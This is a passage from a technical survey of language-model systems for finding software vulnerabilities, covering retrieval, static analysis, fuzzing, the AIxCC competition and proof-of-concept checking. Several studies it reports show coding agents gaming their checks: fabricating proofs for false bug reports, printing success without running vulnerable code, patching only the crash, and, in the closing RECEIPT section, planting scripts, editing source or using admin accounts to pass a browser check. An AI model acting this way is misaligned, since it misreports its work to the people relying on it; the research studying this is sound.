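1. **Index.** GPT-3.5 reads 1,462 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions and writes a note on each: what the function is for, what it does, what caused the flaw and how the developers fixed it. It replaces specific names in the cause and the fix with general descriptions, so that the note can apply to other code.
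2. **Query.** GPT-4 summarises the purpose and the behaviour of the function under review. The two summaries and the code itself make three queries.
3. **Select.** A search engine finds ten notes for each query by matching words, with more weight on rare ones. A note's score is the sum of 1/rank over the three queries. A note that comes second every time scores 1.5 and beats one that comes first once and fourth once, which scores 1.25. The ten best notes go forward.
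4. **Insert.** GPT-4 gets one note at a time, because models often do worse with long prompts. If the code has the cause described in the note and lacks the fix, the system reports a vulnerability and stops. If no note leads to a report, it calls the code safe.

The test covered 592 pairs of kernel functions. Worked back from the paper's error rates, the results were:

| | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Both judged correctly |
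|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 18% | 18% | 5% |
| GPT-4 with similar past code | 23% | 23% | 1% |
| Vul-RAG | 61% | 40% | 21% |

Showing GPT-4 similar code did not help it tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions. Giving it retrieved notes did help, but it also more than doubled the share of patched functions that GPT-4 flagged as vulnerable.

Vul-RAG got 21% of pairs right, below the 25% expected from coin flips, but the other figures imply that it was nearly always right when it gave the two versions different verdicts. It gave them the same verdict in about 79% of pairs and almost never got a pair backwards, calling the vulnerable version safe and the patched one vulnerable. Coin flips would get 25% of pairs backwards, and GPT-4 alone got about as many backwards as right. The notes therefore gave the model useful information, but not enough to tell the two versions apart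 in most pairs.

The notes may help people too. Six programmers checked Vul-RAG's verdicts and were right 60% of the time without the notes and 77% with them. With so few participants, the difference is probably five answers out of 30.

### Do the newer systems do better?

Vul-RAG's successors mostly change what they look up. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) retrieves rules for safe behaviour as well as past cases. For example, the library libgadu once accepted a server's security certificate without checking that it belonged to that server. VulInstruct derived from the fix a rule that programs must make this check, which helped it detect the same omission in another program, e2guardian. On the PrimeVul dataset, with CORRECT's grading, the system judged 17.2% of pairs correctly, compared with about 13% for the best rival. It found 37.7% of the vulnerabilities. It also found a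 previously unknown high-severity flaw in real software.

*VulTriage* (2026) first has the model guess up to two types of flaw, then looks up matching entries in the CWE catalogue. It reports that GPT-4o judged 34% of PrimeVul pairs correctly with this method. That figure can't be compared directly with VulInstruct's 17.2%, which also required a correct explanation. A weakness of the method is that a wrong first guess leads the system to look up the wrong entries.

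Other researchers have had trouble getting such results with other models. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, June 2026) tested the system with a range of open models on 586 pairs of kernel functions. The best model got 29% of pairs right, slightly below the 32% that Vul-RAG's developers had reported for GPT-4o. Larger models were not consistently better, and Qwen3 did as well with 4 billion parameters as with 30 billion. The paper calls this a plateau just above chance. That is a little harsh, because QwQ-32B, one of the best models, labeled the vulnerable function safe and the patched one vulnerable in only about 9% of pairs.

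Kaniewski and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Antal and colleagues on retrieval for Java code. In that study, GPT-5 judged 23.1% of pairs correctly, DeepSeek-V3.1 16.7% and Llama 4 Maverick 32.4%.

*Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, September 2026) made a larger comparison, testing five retrieval systems on PrimeVul with 22 open models of about 3 to 32 billion parameters. With the best model for each system, Vul-RAG got 22% of pairs right, VulTriage 21%, and the other three between 12% and 17%. VulTriage produced enough readable answers with only 5 of the 22 models. The test included no frontier models, which might do better.

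The same researchers then tested whether the poor results came from the search or the model. They gave Vul-RAG notes written from the test vulnerabilities, so the collection always contained the right note, and the search usually ranked a note on the right type of weakness first. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B got 66% of pairs right, up from 22%. The average across models was 51%, and the best, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 73%. Much of the problem is therefore a lack of suitable notes. But even the best model failed on more than a quarter of the pairs when the collection contained a description of the exact flaw.

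The earlier steps can also fail without anyone noticing. In LLM4Vuln, another of the systems, the model Phi-4 was supposed to summarise each function for the search but returned "Code snippet" every time. The knowledge base covers 92 types of weakness but includes only 6 of the 23 types in the system's test set.

A bigger collection isn't always better either. On kernel functions, Vul-RAG got 20% of pairs right with a quarter of its notes, 26% with three quarters and 23% with all of them. The final drop is small and may be chance, though near-duplicate notes could also be crowding out useful ones.

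### Hunting for variants of a known flaw

A known vulnerability can also guide a search for similar ones, as when outside researchers give models curl's new CVEs. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated this for software used to train and run AI models. Many of these projects do similar jobs with independently written code, so a flaw in one may exist in another even if no code was copied.

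One such flaw was in LLaMA-Factory, a tool for fine-tuning models. A user could enter the location of an adapter, a small add-on to a model, and the program loaded the file with `torch.load`. An attacker could hide code in the file, and the program would run it. A similar tool, ms-swift, has the same weakness, but it passes the location in a command that starts a separate program, so an analyser that follows only direct function calls from source to sink can miss the flaw.

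The researchers' system, INFRASCOPE, found it. The search has three stages:

1. One agent describes the known flaw, called the reference: where the attacker's data enters, how it travels, where it does harm and which check is missing. The agent also sorts the target project's files into modules by what they do.
2. A second agent starts with modules that do the same job as the affected ones, then reads those that call them or that they call, and leaves the rest for last. It keeps a record of the files it has read and the ideas it has rejected, so that it doesn't have to repeat work when its prompt fills up.
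3. A third agent checks each candidate against the target's code. Where it can do so safely, it also writes and runs a proof of concept.

The main test used the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, eight references and 20 target projects. INFRASCOPE reported 31 candidates, and the researchers judged 24 of them real, a precision of 77%. All the tools in the comparison together found 69 real vulnerabilities, so INFRASCOPE's recall was at most 35%. Across this test and a separate search of the agent framework OpenClaw, maintainers had acknowledged 11 vulnerabilities, and four had CVE numbers.

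Claude Code searched for variants of the same reference vulnerabilities and reported 25 real ones and 39 false ones, a precision of 39%, using more than seven times as many tokens as INFRASCOPE. Claude Code's prompt included the type of each reference vulnerability and its path from source to sink, so knowledge of a past flaw can't explain INFRASCOPE's higher precision. The difference must come from how INFRASCOPE organises the search and checks the results, although the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

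Most of INFRASCOPE's misses were in code it hadn't examined properly. It stopped after three rounds per project, and in the speech program GPT-SoVITS it hadn't yet opened several files that pass a user's text into shell commands. With more rounds, it had reported the flaws in those files by the eighth, at about three times the cost. In OpenClaw, it moved into irrelevant modules and found the last of three variants only after the researchers corrected a module label by hand.

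### When retrieved text misleads

A past case can resemble the code under review in the wrong respect. In an example from Li and colleagues, a search for cases similar to the message-assembling function returned another function with an integer overflow, in a line that checks input size. The match was quite good, because the original flaw also began with a number that grew too large. But given this case as an example, GPT-4o may wrongly report that the message's input is too short.

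Du and colleagues examined Vul-RAG's mistakes on one class of memory errors. Of 21 false alarms, 10 came from irrelevant notes, which often described little more than a missing check. In the other 11, the note was relevant but the code used a different fix from the one described. In the lamp shop's case, a model given a note that describes a parameterised query as the fix for SQL injection may flag code that is safe because of a strict `isalnum` check.

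Past cases are least useful for unfamiliar flaws. Of Vul-RAG's 19 misses in the same class, the collection had no relevant note for 12. A system that labels code safe when no note applies will miss such flaws unless the model recognises them without help.

Models can overlook a decisive line in a long prompt, so adding everything that might be relevant isn't a solution. Some small models also fail to give usable answers when prompts are long. In the CORRECT study, a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 gave unusable answers, such as endless repetition, in 32% of cases. The prompts that caused this averaged about 12,300 tokens, compared with 5,800 for the others. Current frontier models handle far longer prompts, but a large repository still exceeds what they can read at once.

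Retrieval also doesn't check the model's conclusion. The retrieved definition of `sanitize` shows that the function only strips spaces, but the model can still call the query safe. The models in Snyk's benchmark were given the definition of `dbQuery` and still misjudged it.

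## Can program analysis check what a model claims?

Program analysis can check some of a model's claims, such as whether user input reaches a query or whether two conditions can both be true. Its result doesn't depend on how convincing the model's explanation is, but it does depend on a description of the program, and a model often supplies part of that description. Engineers divide the work in three ways. The analyser can raise alerts for a model to filter, the model can specify what the analyser should look for, or the model can propose a flaw for a checker to test.

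### The analyser raises alerts and a model filters them

OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) demonstrates filtering on crAPI, a deliberately vulnerable web application. A rule-based scanner flags a database query, and an agent that specialises in injection looks for the attacker's input, the query and any check between them. The check it finds is a serializer, a component that validates incoming data. But the serializer's rules are in a file the agent doesn't have, so it can't determine whether they would stop an attack.

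A second model then reviews the case, and ordinary Python code makes the final decision. If either model has named a missing fact that could change the verdict, the code marks the finding "needs review", even if the other model disagrees. This prevents either model from dismissing a missing fact once it has been named, but it doesn't help if neither model notices that a fact is missing.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, measured alert filtering at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They used 433 alerts from the company's own analyser, of which Tencent's reviewers had already judged 328 false and 105 real. The alerts concerned null pointers, out-of-bounds access and division by zero, so some of the real ones may be bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

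The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to collect the conditions along a reported path, and an agent then judges whether the program can really follow it. Each verdict was the majority of three runs. These are the results, with counts worked back from the paper's percentages:

| Method and model | False alerts removed (of 328) | Real bugs lost (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, Claude Opus 4 | 85 | 18 |
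| LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 309 | 13 |
| LLM4PFA, DeepSeek-R1 | 311 | 15 |
| LLM4PFA, Qwen3-Coder | 322 | 22 |
| LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 322 | 26 |

LLM4PFA removed far more false alerts than a simple prompt to the same model and lost fewer real bugs. But no version kept more than 88% of the real bugs, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that companies expect to keep at least 90%.

Across all the methods, an alert cost between $0.0011 and $0.12 to review. LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 was the most expensive, and at that price all 433 alerts would cost about $52. A person needs about 10 minutes per alert, or 72 hours for one round of review. After filtering, 111 alerts remain, which take less than 19 hours. Tencent normally has a second person recheck every alert that the first one dismisses, and the paper suggests that a model could replace one of the two rounds. That would save less time, but a person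 could still notice the 13 lost bugs.

The test was probably easier than everyday use. The researchers excluded alerts with missing code or no clear verdict, and they report that most alerts involved only short pieces of code. The alerts that every method got wrong were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditions. However, the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *With a Little Help from My LLM Friends* (2025), which tested models on Semgrep's alerts for Java, found that some models made the results less accurate but each new model did better.

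### The model tells the analyser what to look for

A filter can't recover a vulnerability that raised no alert. CodeQL, for example, has descriptions of sources and sinks for more than 360 Java library modules, but it can miss a flaw involving a library function it has no description for. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, had a model fill these gaps. One of their examples is a vulnerability in cron-utils, a Java library for handling schedules:

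1. CodeQL lists the outside functions that the library calls and the inputs that its own public functions accept.
2. The model labels them. It marks the text passed to `isValid`, which checks a schedule, as a source. It marks `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`, which builds an error message, as a sink, because that function can execute expressions inside the message.
3. CodeQL traces the data. `isValid` passes the text to a parser, which rejects it with an error that quotes the text. `isValid` then passes that error message to the sink, so an attacker can hide a command in an invalid schedule.
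4. CodeQL reports eight such paths. The model reads the code along each one and rejects five, leaving the real vulnerability and two others.

GPT-4's explanation in the last step was less convincing than its verdict. It called the code vulnerable but added that this was "speculative" without evidence that the program executes the message. The function had already been labelled a sink because of that evidence.

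On 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, CodeQL alone found 27 and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. On average, about 85% of IRIS's findings were false, compared with 90% of CodeQL's. *vEcho* (2026), which presents a rival system, criticises IRIS's final filter for examining only the path that CodeQL reported, which means the filter would miss a protection elsewhere in the project.

How much can better descriptions achieve? Li and colleagues, the separate team that compared detectors on whole projects, tested this on 50 known memory leaks in C and C++ code. They ran four tools as usual, then again with a complete list of the functions that allocate and release memory in each project:

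| Tool | Leaks found as usual | With the complete list |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 24 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 34 | 45 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 48 |

In one case, a function allocated a message with `nlmsg_new` and returned early without releasing it. Codex and Claude Code searched the file for allocation functions but missed `nlmsg_new` among more than 17,000 lines. A perfect list of allocation functions is the best case, and a model that has to write the list itself will omit some.

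A model can also write the whole query. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) reports that such queries, using CodeQL's own sources and sinks, found 55 of 132 Java vulnerabilities and produced 256 false positives. They found more of the vulnerabilities than CodeQL's built-in queries. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that QLCoder, another system that writes queries, did worse when its agent could compile and run queries without restriction, because the agent did so too often.

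Sources and sinks also don't capture flaws such as use-after-free, which depend on the order of operations and on which pointers refer to the same memory. *ARQ* (2026) addresses this by generating contrasting test programs, confirming their behaviour with memory-error detectors, and using them to refine an existing query.

### Ruling out an impossible path

When a model proposes a flaw, it can also name the path that leads there. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, can then test whether any input would take that path. Suppose a model reports that this function can write past the end of `buf`:

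```c
void copy_name(const char *src, unsigned int n) {
  char buf[100];
  if (n < 10)                // 1
    memcpy(buf, src, n);     // 2: copies n bytes into buf
}
```

The program reaches line 2 only if `n` is below 10, and the copy overflows only if `n` is above 100. The analyser therefore asks the solver for a value that satisfies

*n* < 10 and *n* > 100.

There is none, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the finding is false, however plausible the model's explanation. If line 1 were `n < 1000`, it would return a value such as 101, which an engineer could use to build a test.

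The solver's answer is reliable only if the formula matches what the C program does. If the function declares `n` as `int` instead of `unsigned int`, `n` can be negative, and −1 passes the check on line 1. But `memcpy` expects an unsigned length, so on a typical 64-bit machine −1 becomes 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, and the buffer overflows. A tool that still describes the flaw as *n* > 100 will get the same answer, "unsatisfiable", and discard a real vulnerability, even though the solver handled the formula correctly.

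### Checking every path up to a limit

Refuting one path says nothing about the others, and a loop creates a new path for every possible number of repetitions. Bounded model checking covers many paths at once by limiting how often each loop can repeat. Take this loop:

```c
char buf[16];
for (int i = 0; i < len; i++)
  buf[i] = src[i];
```

With a limit of 10, the checker replaces the loop with ten copies of its body, each of which runs only if `i` is still below `len`. It translates the result into one large formula, adds the rule that every write must stay inside `buf`, and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks the rule. The solver finds none, because ten repetitions reach only `buf[9]`. With a limit of 17, the solver finds `len = 17`, which causes a write to `buf[16]`, one place past the end.

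The first run therefore guarantees that no input can break this rule within ten repetitions, provided that the checker represents the language, the libraries and the rest of the program correctly. Many checkers also test whether a loop can run past the limit, and here they would warn that it can. If earlier code rejected every `len` above 8, ten repetitions would cover everything the loop can do, and the guarantee would hold for every run of the program. It would still cover only writes outside `buf`, not whether the copied data is secret or who is allowed to call the function.

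Du and colleagues note that people used model checking and solvers to remove false alerts long before language models. These methods are precise but struggle with large programs, and developers often build them for one analyser.

### RepoAudit tests the model's paths

*RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets a model trace the paths and then tests what it reports. One of the bugs it found was in sofa-pbrpc, a communication library. A simple pattern search finds a line in the function `field2json` that sets a pointer to null. The model reads `field2json` and reports that the function returns the null pointer under one condition. RepoAudit then gives the model the calling function, `parse_msg`, which uses the returned pointer without checking it, completing the path from the null value to the crash.

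RepoAudit applies two checks. The first uses a parser to confirm that the steps are in an order the program can follow, and rejects a claim that a value travels from a later line to an earlier one on the same path. The second checks whether the conditions in the different functions contradict each other, as a solver does for `n`. RepoAudit uses the language model for this instead of a solver, partly because translating real code into formulas is slow and often fails. LLMDFA, an earlier system, can use the solver Z3 for this step.

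With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RepoAudit found 40 real bugs in 15 projects and reported 11 false ones. Without its two checks, it found the same 40 but reported 38 false ones, so the checks raised precision from 51% to 78% without losing any real bugs. The researchers switched both checks off together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the parser and how much from the model.

A model can get such logic wrong even in a short function. In the paper's example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the contradiction between the conditions on lines 5 and 13 of `field2json`. According to the paper, no path can therefore go through both line 6 and line 14, but one of the three paths the model listed as possible does.

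RepoAudit did much worse in the later comparison by Li and colleagues. With GPT-5.4, it found only 2 of 110 known C and C++ vulnerabilities, while Codex found 66 and Claude Code 65. RepoAudit starts from a fixed list of functions and values, so it never examined most of the relevant code, and checking the paths it proposes cannot reveal vulnerabilities in code it didn't examine. It cost Guo and colleagues an average of $2.54 per project, but the most expensive project in the later comparison cost $1,248 with the same model.

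### KNighter turns a patch into a checker

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *KNighter*, used a model to write checkers that can then run without it. One of their examples starts from a patch to a Linux driver. The driver called `devm_kzalloc`, which reserves memory and returns null if it fails, and used the result without checking it. KNighter turned the patch into a checker like this:

1. The model describes the mistake, then plans and writes a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer, a common tool for C code. The checker marks each result of `devm_kzalloc` as unchecked, removes the mark when the code tests for null, and warns if the code uses a pointer that still has the mark.
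2. KNighter runs the checker on the code before and after the patch. It must give fewer warnings on the patched version, and fewer than 50 in total there.
3. The checker scans the whole kernel, and a model reviews five of its warnings. If too many look false, the model revises the checker. In this case, the first version didn't recognise `if (unlikely(!pmx))` as a test for null, apparently because of the word `unlikely`, which only helps the compiler optimise.
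4. The revised checker must stop giving those false warnings and still pass the test on the original patch.

The checker found three new vulnerabilities, one of which became CVE-2024-50103. Linux calls `devm_kzalloc` more than 7,000 times, so running a checker over them all is much cheaper than asking a model about each one. Writing a checker cost about $0.24 per patch with o3-mini.

The test on the patch filtered out many bad checkers. The model made 273 failed attempts on 61 patches, and in 207 of them the checker ran but did not distinguish the two versions, usually giving no warning on either. The model produced a checker that passed for 39 of the patches.

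Passing shows only that a checker works on one example. After revision and filtering by a model, the checkers produced 90 reports from the whole kernel, and 29 of them were false. Most of the false reports came from checkers that missed a condition in the code, such as an earlier test of a pointer. In a separate test, the filtering model rejected none of the seven real bugs, but a filter that rejects 20% of real bugs would still do that well about one time in five.

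The checkers, including those from a later set of 100 patches, found 92 new bugs, and developers confirmed 77 of them. Smatch, an established analyser for the kernel, reported none of the real bugs. But when Li and colleagues used checkers from 18 of KNighter's patches in their comparison, KNighter found none of the 110 known vulnerabilities. The two results are compatible because a checker for one mistake can find new instances of it across the kernel and still miss almost everything else.

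### What the checker takes for granted

An analyser inherits any mistake in the descriptions a model gives it. A false sink, such as `Map.put()` in IRIS, leads to false findings, and a false sanitizer hides vulnerabilities. If a model describes the lamp shop's `sanitize` function as making text safe, although it only strips spaces, the analyser will stop following the text there and report nothing. IRIS avoids this risk because it doesn't use the model to identify sanitizers, but it then has to rely on the final filter to recognise a project's own checks.

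Missing facts have the same effect as wrong ones. RepoAudit reported a possible null pointer in code that reads a network configuration. The function returns null only if a name is missing, and an earlier validation step guarantees that the name is present. The model's analysis didn't include this guarantee. A solver would have made the same mistake, because the path is possible without the guarantee.

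Mistakes can also spread when a model and an analyser take turns. *Interleaving static analysis and LLM prompting with applications to error specification inference* (Chapman, Rubio-González and Thakur, 2025) uses this approach to work out which values C functions return when they fail. The analyser's results go into the model's prompt, and the model's answers go into the next analysis, so a wrong answer about one function could lead to wrong conclusions about the functions that call it. VERA reduces this risk for memory errors by comparing the model's list of operations with the source code.

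Some code is hard to describe at all. A Python program can choose a function while it runs:

```python
action = request.args["action"]
getattr(handlers, action)(request)
```

The visitor's text decides which function the second line calls. An analyser can assume that the line might call any function in `handlers` and raise false alarms, or ignore the call and miss vulnerabilities. Program size is another obstacle. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions in a row create about a million paths, and Guo and colleagues counted more than a million data-flow connections in a single project of about 71,000 lines. Analysers therefore simplify. RepoAudit, for example, follows a value through at most four functions.

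Many analysers also have to compile the project first. Of RepoAudit's 15 test projects, two failed to compile and another five crashed Infer, Meta's analyser. IRIS could not be used on Tencent's code because CodeQL needed the whole repository to compile.

Authorisation flaws pose a different problem, because the rule that the program breaks is often not written down. Suppose the lamp shop shows an order to any logged-in user who enters its number. An analyser can confirm that the number can't cause SQL injection, but it can't determine that customers should see only their own orders unless somebody states that rule. Once somebody does, the analyser can look for paths to the order page that skip the ownership check. A model could suggest the rule after reading the code, but the rule might omit an exception for support staff, who are allowed to see every order, and the analyser would then report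 their access as a flaw. Business logic is similar, because the shop decides, for example, whether a customer may use the same discount code twice, and no solver can work that out from the code alone.

### The check is repeatable, but the proposals may not be

Given the same code, labels and settings, an analyser normally reports the same paths on every run. But the findings can change if a model writes new labels or checkers for each scan. KNighter needed 2.4 attempts on average to produce a checker that passed, and another run on the same patch might produce one that covers slightly different cases.

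Teams can avoid this by saving the labels or the checker. A person can review them once, and every later scan can use them without asking the model again. Any change in the findings then comes from a change in the code or the analyser.

Checking a model's claims with program analysis doesn't make the results repeatable when the model proposes new paths on every run. RepoAudit found between 33 and 40 real bugs in the same projects, depending on the temperature setting, although its checking procedure stayed the same. Even if a checker consistently rejects false paths, it can't confirm a real path that the model leaves out.

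## Does a working proof of concept settle the matter?

A working proof of concept is better evidence than an explanation because it shows what the program did in at least one run. It doesn't settle the matter, because the test itself may have caused the failure, or may do something that no attacker could. Coding agents also offer proofs for bugs that don't exist. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 96 false bug reports each, and one agent offered a supposed proof for 82 of them and the other for 92. A failed attempt to produce a proof of concept settles even less, because many vulnerabilities never cause a crash.

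### Running the program instead of reading it

To test the report of an SQL injection in the lamp shop, an engineer could do this:

1. Build the shop in an isolated environment with two invented customers, and give the second customer an item with a long random name.
2. Log in as the first customer and search for an ordinary lamp. The random name should not appear.
3. Send the input from the report. If the random name now appears, one customer has read another's data.
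4. Replace the query with a parameterised one, rebuild the shop and send the same input. The random name should be gone.

Step 2 rules out the possibility that the shop shows everybody's items anyway, and step 4 links the leak to the query. A model can't guess the random name, so it can't fake the result by describing a leak that never happened.

### What a memory-error detector establishes

Memory errors are harder to observe, because a program that writes one place past the end of a buffer often keeps running normally. AddressSanitizer makes such errors visible by adding checks when the engineer compiles the program and surrounding each block of memory with a forbidden zone. If the program touches a forbidden zone, it stops and prints the line and the type of error. Freed memory is also off limits for a while, so AddressSanitizer can catch a use-after-free like the one in `evict_entry`.

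A report from the detector shows that the tested build misused memory at a specific line when given a specific input. An attacker may still be unable to supply that input or gain anything from the error. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads one byte too many, an error that is hard to exploit on its own.

The test program can also be at fault. To test a library, engineers write a small program called a harness, which passes data to one of the library's functions. A fuzzer then runs the harness again and again with varied inputs. Suppose a library contains this function:

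```c
/* buf must have room for len bytes */
void clear(char *buf, size_t len) {
  memset(buf, 0, len);
}
```

If a harness passes an 8-byte buffer and a length of 64, AddressSanitizer will correctly report an overflow. But the harness broke the rule in the comment. If every real caller follows that rule, the library has no vulnerability.

Models that write harnesses often make this mistake. According to *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), 84.4% of the 199 crashes from an earlier tool, CKGFuzzer, came from harnesses that misused the library. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes for its own tool. Most of the false crashes happened because harnesses called internal functions too early or with invalid arguments.

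Repeating the test through the interface that real programs use can expose such errors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) did this for machine-learning libraries and found that some apparent bugs in their internal C++ functions were false positives when tested from Python.

### A competition that paid for crashes

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, based its scoring on execution. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. The scored tasks used real C and Java projects containing 63 known vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had planted. Previously unknown flaws also counted, according to DARPA.

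The scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) awarded up to 2 points for an input that caused a reproducible crash and nothing for one that did not. A patch could earn up to 6 points. It had to pass the project's functional tests and stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had for that flaw. The organisers then multiplied a team's points on each task by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy a team lost almost nothing, at 50% it lost 6%, and at 40% it lost 13%. Team Atlanta, which won, calculates that its rival Theori kept about 90% of its points with an accuracy of 44.4%. This is much more lenient than a maintainer would be if more than half of the submissions were wrong or redundant. Even so, the penalty cost Theori second place.

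Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later tested how hard the 63 vulnerabilities were to find. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of them under laboratory conditions, and the teams' systems had found 22 of the other 29 during the competition. Zhang and colleagues credit language models for much of that, because the models could work out complicated input formats and conditions that random changes to an input rarely satisfy. The systems also found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 10 projects and patched 12 of them.

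The study also shows a weakness in comparing a program before and after a patch. Claude Code and a simpler agent, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote 110 patches that passed all the automatic checks. Experts found 46 of them wrong. Some only suppressed the crash, for instance by capping how often an endless loop repeats without fixing its cause. So the disappearance of a crash after a patch doesn't prove that the patch or the explanation behind it addresses the right defect. In the lamp shop, switching off the search would also pass step 4.

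### Antiproof asks for more than a crash

Shakevsky and colleagues distinguish a proof of vulnerability, which breaks a security property in a test build, from a proof of exploitability, which gives an attacker a new capability on the software as people would deploy it. Their system, Antiproof, from July 2026, tries to produce both:

1. A language model studies known vulnerabilities and writes detectors, which are rules for searching code. It revises them until they miss none of the examples and raise few false alarms. The 32 detectors cover 45 types of weakness.
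2. The detectors search a project for routes from code that an outsider can reach to dangerous functions. They follow possible routes without tracking the data exactly, so they flag many harmless places but miss less.
3. For each candidate, a model writes a proof of vulnerability. The test build contains memory-error detectors, or extra checks that crash the program when it breaks some other security rule.
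4. A model then attacks a running copy of the software over a network. A small trusted program sets the challenge and checks the result. To show that it can read files, for example, the attack must return a random secret stored in a file on the target.

In the last step, the secret serves the same purpose as the random item name in the lamp shop. People still have to review the trusted programs and test environments, but can reuse both for many findings.

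Step 2 found a serious flaw that let attackers log in without a password through telnetd, a remote-login program. CodeQL misses the flaw unless someone describes telnetd's custom memory allocator to it, because the attacker's text passes through that allocator.

On 66 known vulnerabilities, Antiproof found 64 with GPT-5.5 and between 59 and 62 with four other models. Claude Code and Codex working alone averaged 37 to 39, though they had only 30 minutes per project. It is unclear from the paper whether the 66 were also among the examples used to refine the detectors, which would inflate the result. The detectors also flagged 32,705 candidates in these projects, so they rely heavily on the later steps.

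The team then scanned the current versions of 50 widely used projects for $2,828. These are the totals and four of the projects:

| Project | Candidates | Proofs of vulnerability | Proofs of exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 4,118 | 190 | 65 |
| FreeBSD | 3,828 | 180 | 3 |
| QEMU | 460 | 36 | 0 |
| vLLM | 251 | 56 | 49 |
| All 50 | 17,574 | 1,212 | 510 |

Only 42% of the proofs of vulnerability led to a proof of exploitability. The rest may be harmless defects, or the model may have failed to build an attack that a skilled person could. OpenBSD and FreeBSD belong to the same family of operating systems, so the gap between 65 and 3 may be due as much to the test environments as to the code.

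The team selected 100 findings for manual review and had received 12 CVE numbers when it published. It does not report how many of the 100 failed, so the precision of the 510 proofs is unknown. Some of the proofs may also fall outside what a project promises to protect against. Shakevsky and colleagues add that maintainers sometimes dispute flaws that attackers later exploit.

### How many generated proofs are invalid?

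Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 192 bug reports about seven large programs, including Chromium and OpenSSL. Half of the reports were true. The agents had to write a valid proof of concept or state that none was possible. People then checked every proof and rejected those that imitated the program instead of running it, relied on an unrealistic setup, or failed for an unrelated reason.

AnyPoC, the team's own system, splits the work. One agent checks the facts in the report, a second writes and runs the proof, and a third reruns it in a fresh environment without seeing the second agent's reasoning. The team ran it on the same models as the ordinary agents:

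| System | Valid proofs of true reports (of 96) | Invalid proofs of true reports | "Proofs" of false reports (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 43 | 51 | 92 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 47 | 40 | 82 |
| AnyPoC, Opus 4.5 | 62 | 6 | 14 |
| AnyPoC, GPT-5.2-Codex | 61 | 2 | 4 |

Only 23% of the proofs from Claude Code and 28% of those from Codex were valid, compared with 76% and 91% for AnyPoC. The comparison somewhat favours AnyPoC, because a quarter of the reports were false ones it had already rejected during an earlier search. But AnyPoC also rejected most of the false reports that other people had submitted to the projects, 40 of 48 with one model and 47 of 48 with the other.

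Most of the filtering happened before any proof existed. On average, the fact-checking agent caught 72% of the rejected false reports, and the final rerun caught only 7%. One report claimed that a call in the program Wasmtime broke a rule of the Rust language. The agent compared two versions of Rust's documentation and found that the rule had changed.

*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured whether proofs of concept that looked successful had run the vulnerable code at all. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and a small open model wrote Java programs meant to demonstrate 20 known vulnerabilities. Of 338 attempts, 116 finished without an error and printed a success message, but 51 of those (44%) never reached the vulnerable code.

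In one of these failures, the vulnerability was in a library that unpacks archives. The model wrote its own unsafe unpacking function, ran it and reported success without calling the library's function. Another proof of concept printed the success message whether or not the attack had worked. A third created the file that was supposed to prove an attack, but through an ordinary, permitted call.

A log of the executed lines exposes all three, but reaching the vulnerable code doesn't prove that the attack worked either. Models have improved since 2025, so the 44% figure is probably out of date.

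### When the agent works on the test instead of the flaw

An automatic check can make matters worse if the agent can influence it. Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, studied this with Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The agent searched web applications for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another user's browser. The team started with an agent that judged its own work, then added one safeguard at a time. On 27 applications, the results were:

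| Safeguards | Reports | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| A browser must confirm that the script ran | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| The test also uses a fresh copy of the application | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| The proof may use only what an attacker and a victim could do | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| The attacker and the victim also have separate accounts | 14 | 14 | 100% |

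Requiring a real browser doubled the number of real findings, but precision fell from 45% to 9% because the agent found other ways to make a script run. It planted the script directly in the database, edited the application's source code, or ran the script itself in the browser meant to detect it. It also used an administrator's account, which may have permission to publish scripts anyway.

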